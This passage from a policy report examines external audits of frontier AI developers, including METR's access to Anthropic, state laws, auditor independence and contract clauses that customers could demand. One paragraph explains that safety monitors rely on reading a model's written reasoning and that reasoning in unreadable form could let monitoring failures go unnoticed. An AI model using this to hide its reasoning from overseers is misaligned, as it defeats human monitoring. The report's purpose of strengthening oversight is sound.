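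METR's arrangement seems to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. Interviews, internal documents and several months on site are typical of AAL-2. But six people can verify only a small part of what a large company does, and METR's first agreement ran for only eight weeks. An AAL-2 auditor should also be accredited, but nobody yet accredits auditors for frontier AI.

METR published reviews relating to Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. SecureBio had already published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, so little of their work could have been published by early December. These reviews are useful, but each examines particular risks or part of a company's case, and none appears to be the audit of a whole developer that Brundage and colleagues propose.

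### The White House accord and state laws

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes it as an agreement to conduct independent evaluations. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so it is closer to a signed attestation about future conduct than to a regulation.

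States have gone further on disclosure than on auditing. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. New York's RAISE Act has similar disclosure duties and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Neither law requires developers to hire an outside auditor, but Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028.

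Two California bills from 2025 dealt with auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits over injuries. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct. It would not have required anyone to undergo an audit.

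| Arrangement | Who checks | Against what | Who pays | Who sees the result | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR inside Anthropic | Six METR employees | Anthropic's claims and METR's own view of the risks | Developers give METR free access and computing credits | The public, apart from redactions | Bad publicity |
| White House accord | An external auditor | The company's commitments | Presumably the company | Nothing legally obliges the company to publish it | No legal penalty |
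| SB 53 | The developer, with enforcement by the attorney general | The developer's own framework | The developer | The public sees the framework; the state gets incident reports and risk summaries | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | The developer, overseen by a state office | The developer's own framework | The developer | Much the same as in California | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
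| SB 813, as introduced | A private body approved by the state | That body's approved plan | Presumably the developer | The body and the state | Loss of certification and its legal protection |

The fines are small for companies of this size. If a $1 million fine were the only cost, a developer would profit from any violation that gained it more than that, even if it was certain to be caught. The publicity would probably cost a developer more than the fine. Stelling and colleagues write that it is legally unclear what would count as violating a framework. Enforcement also depends on the attorney general learning about the violation, which an outside audit would make more likely.

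SB 813 instead offered developers legal protection as an incentive to seek certification. Brundage and colleagues say such protection needs very careful limits. If a developer could earn broad protection from a shallow audit by unqualified people, almost everyone else would be worse off.

### Objections to outside audits

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and argues that such a small team will spend most of its time just keeping up with the documents. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure.

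He is right about what six people can cover, but this is a reason to expand the team. The European code's chairs expected only 5 to 15 companies to have its strictest duties. Giving each company 20 full-time auditors would take 100 to 300 people. That is a small profession, though it would compete for staff with some of the world's best-paying employers. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers and letting a lead auditor bring in specialists on biology or security. They also warn against demanding more audits than qualified people can perform, because auditors would work less thoroughly. A shortage of assessors can also threaten a whole programme, and it was one of the reasons officials gave for suspending the Pentagon's certification programme.

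Developers worry that auditors will leak trade secrets or information that would help criminals misuse a model. Financial auditors routinely handle sensitive information, and evaluators can take similar precautions. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which limits information to certain people within METR. Anthropic can also leave secrets out of what it publishes and still share them with METR.

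This works less well for information that METR cannot see. A source told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. Model architecture may be an example. Monitors at OpenAI and Anthropic rely partly on reading a model's written reasoning, and a model with a new architecture might do more of its reasoning in a form that people cannot read. An evaluator who knew nothing about the architecture might overestimate how well the monitors work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

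METR took no money for its OpenAI investigation, so it avoided the usual conflict of an auditor paid by its client. But Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and METR says that the companies it has worked with also provide access and tokens for its research and engineering. An evaluator that angered all of them could lose much of its ability to work. Brundage and colleagues would forbid lead auditors to own shares in the company they audit, require breaks before people move between the two, and stop auditors from depending heavily on one client's fees. At AAL-3, someone other than the developer would have to provide the money. They also want a body that inspects auditors and can revoke their accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees accountants of US public companies. If that body also assigned auditors to developers, companies could not pick lenient ones.

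A standards committee may take years to write a test that a new model makes obsolete in months, and developers will learn to satisfy the test without reducing the risk. Brundage and colleagues would keep an audit's goals fixed and let auditors change their methods. For example, a rule could say that testers must try as hard as a capable attacker would, without listing the prompts to use. This gives auditors more discretion, which makes their competence and independence more important. It also makes audits harder to compare, so a buyer might struggle to tell a strict auditor from a lenient one.

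### What a customer can put in a contract

Brundage and colleagues expect customers to help create demand for audits. If a trusted auditor publishes one assessment, thousands of buyers don't each have to investigate the developer, and a careful developer can prove that it differs from a competitor that merely makes the same claims. They recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI, with especially strong requirements in health and defence, so a public hospital would be an obvious place to start.

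There are slight signs that buyers have begun to ask for outside evidence. According to a podcast's account of a Gartner survey, cited by 张, 8% of companies' requests for AI proposals now require the vendor to supply a red-team report (a report on attempts to attack the system), up from 1.6% a year earlier. The figure is third-hand, and a red-team report covers much less than an audit.

A customer could require an AAL-1 audit in a contract today, since evaluators have already done similar work. For AAL-2, the customer would do better to describe the access the auditor must have than to name the level, because there are no accredited auditors yet. The description has to be specific. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, and that outside evaluators often get too little access, information and time.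 They propose common terms for kinds of access, which a contract could borrow.

The hospital has no realistic chance of sending its own auditors into Anthropic or OpenAI. It could ask the developer to commit to an arrangement that serves all its customers:

1. At least once a year, an outside evaluator reviews the developer's risk assessments and its testing and use of unreleased models.
2. The evaluator can publish without the developer's approval, apart from redactions in categories listed in the contract.
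3. The published review states its scope, who paid for it, and what the developer refused to show.
4. The developer tells customers within 30 days which serious findings it will fix and by when.
5. A customer can leave without owing further minimum payments if the developer ends the arrangement or misses a deadline for a serious fix.

Anthropic already does something close to what the first two clauses ask, so agreeing to them would require little change as long as METR remains involved. The fifth clause would be the hardest to get and the most valuable, because it would give customers a remedy if Anthropic ended an arrangement that is currently voluntary.

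The price of the audit should not be the main obstacle. If a developer split the cost of a $1 million AAL-2 audit equally among 1,000 customers, each would pay $1,000. The developer would also have to commit staff time, share some confidential information and risk publishing unfavorable findings about itself. A single hospital's business is unlikely to make that worthwhile, so large customers would have to ask for an audit too.

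Brundage and colleagues also say that market pressure will not be enough, even if many customers ask for audits. A developer may gain a short-term advantage by cutting corners, and market discipline could come late in a young industry that may be years from steady profits. If only responsible developers pay for audits, their less careful rivals gain an advantage. Insurers can help with the ordinary risks of using AI, but are less suited to the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Government purchasing rules reach only developers that sell to governments. Safe Superintelligence, one of the paper's examples, does not prioritise selling to businesses or releasing models to the public, so customers have little to withhold from it, and only a law could make it accept an auditor.
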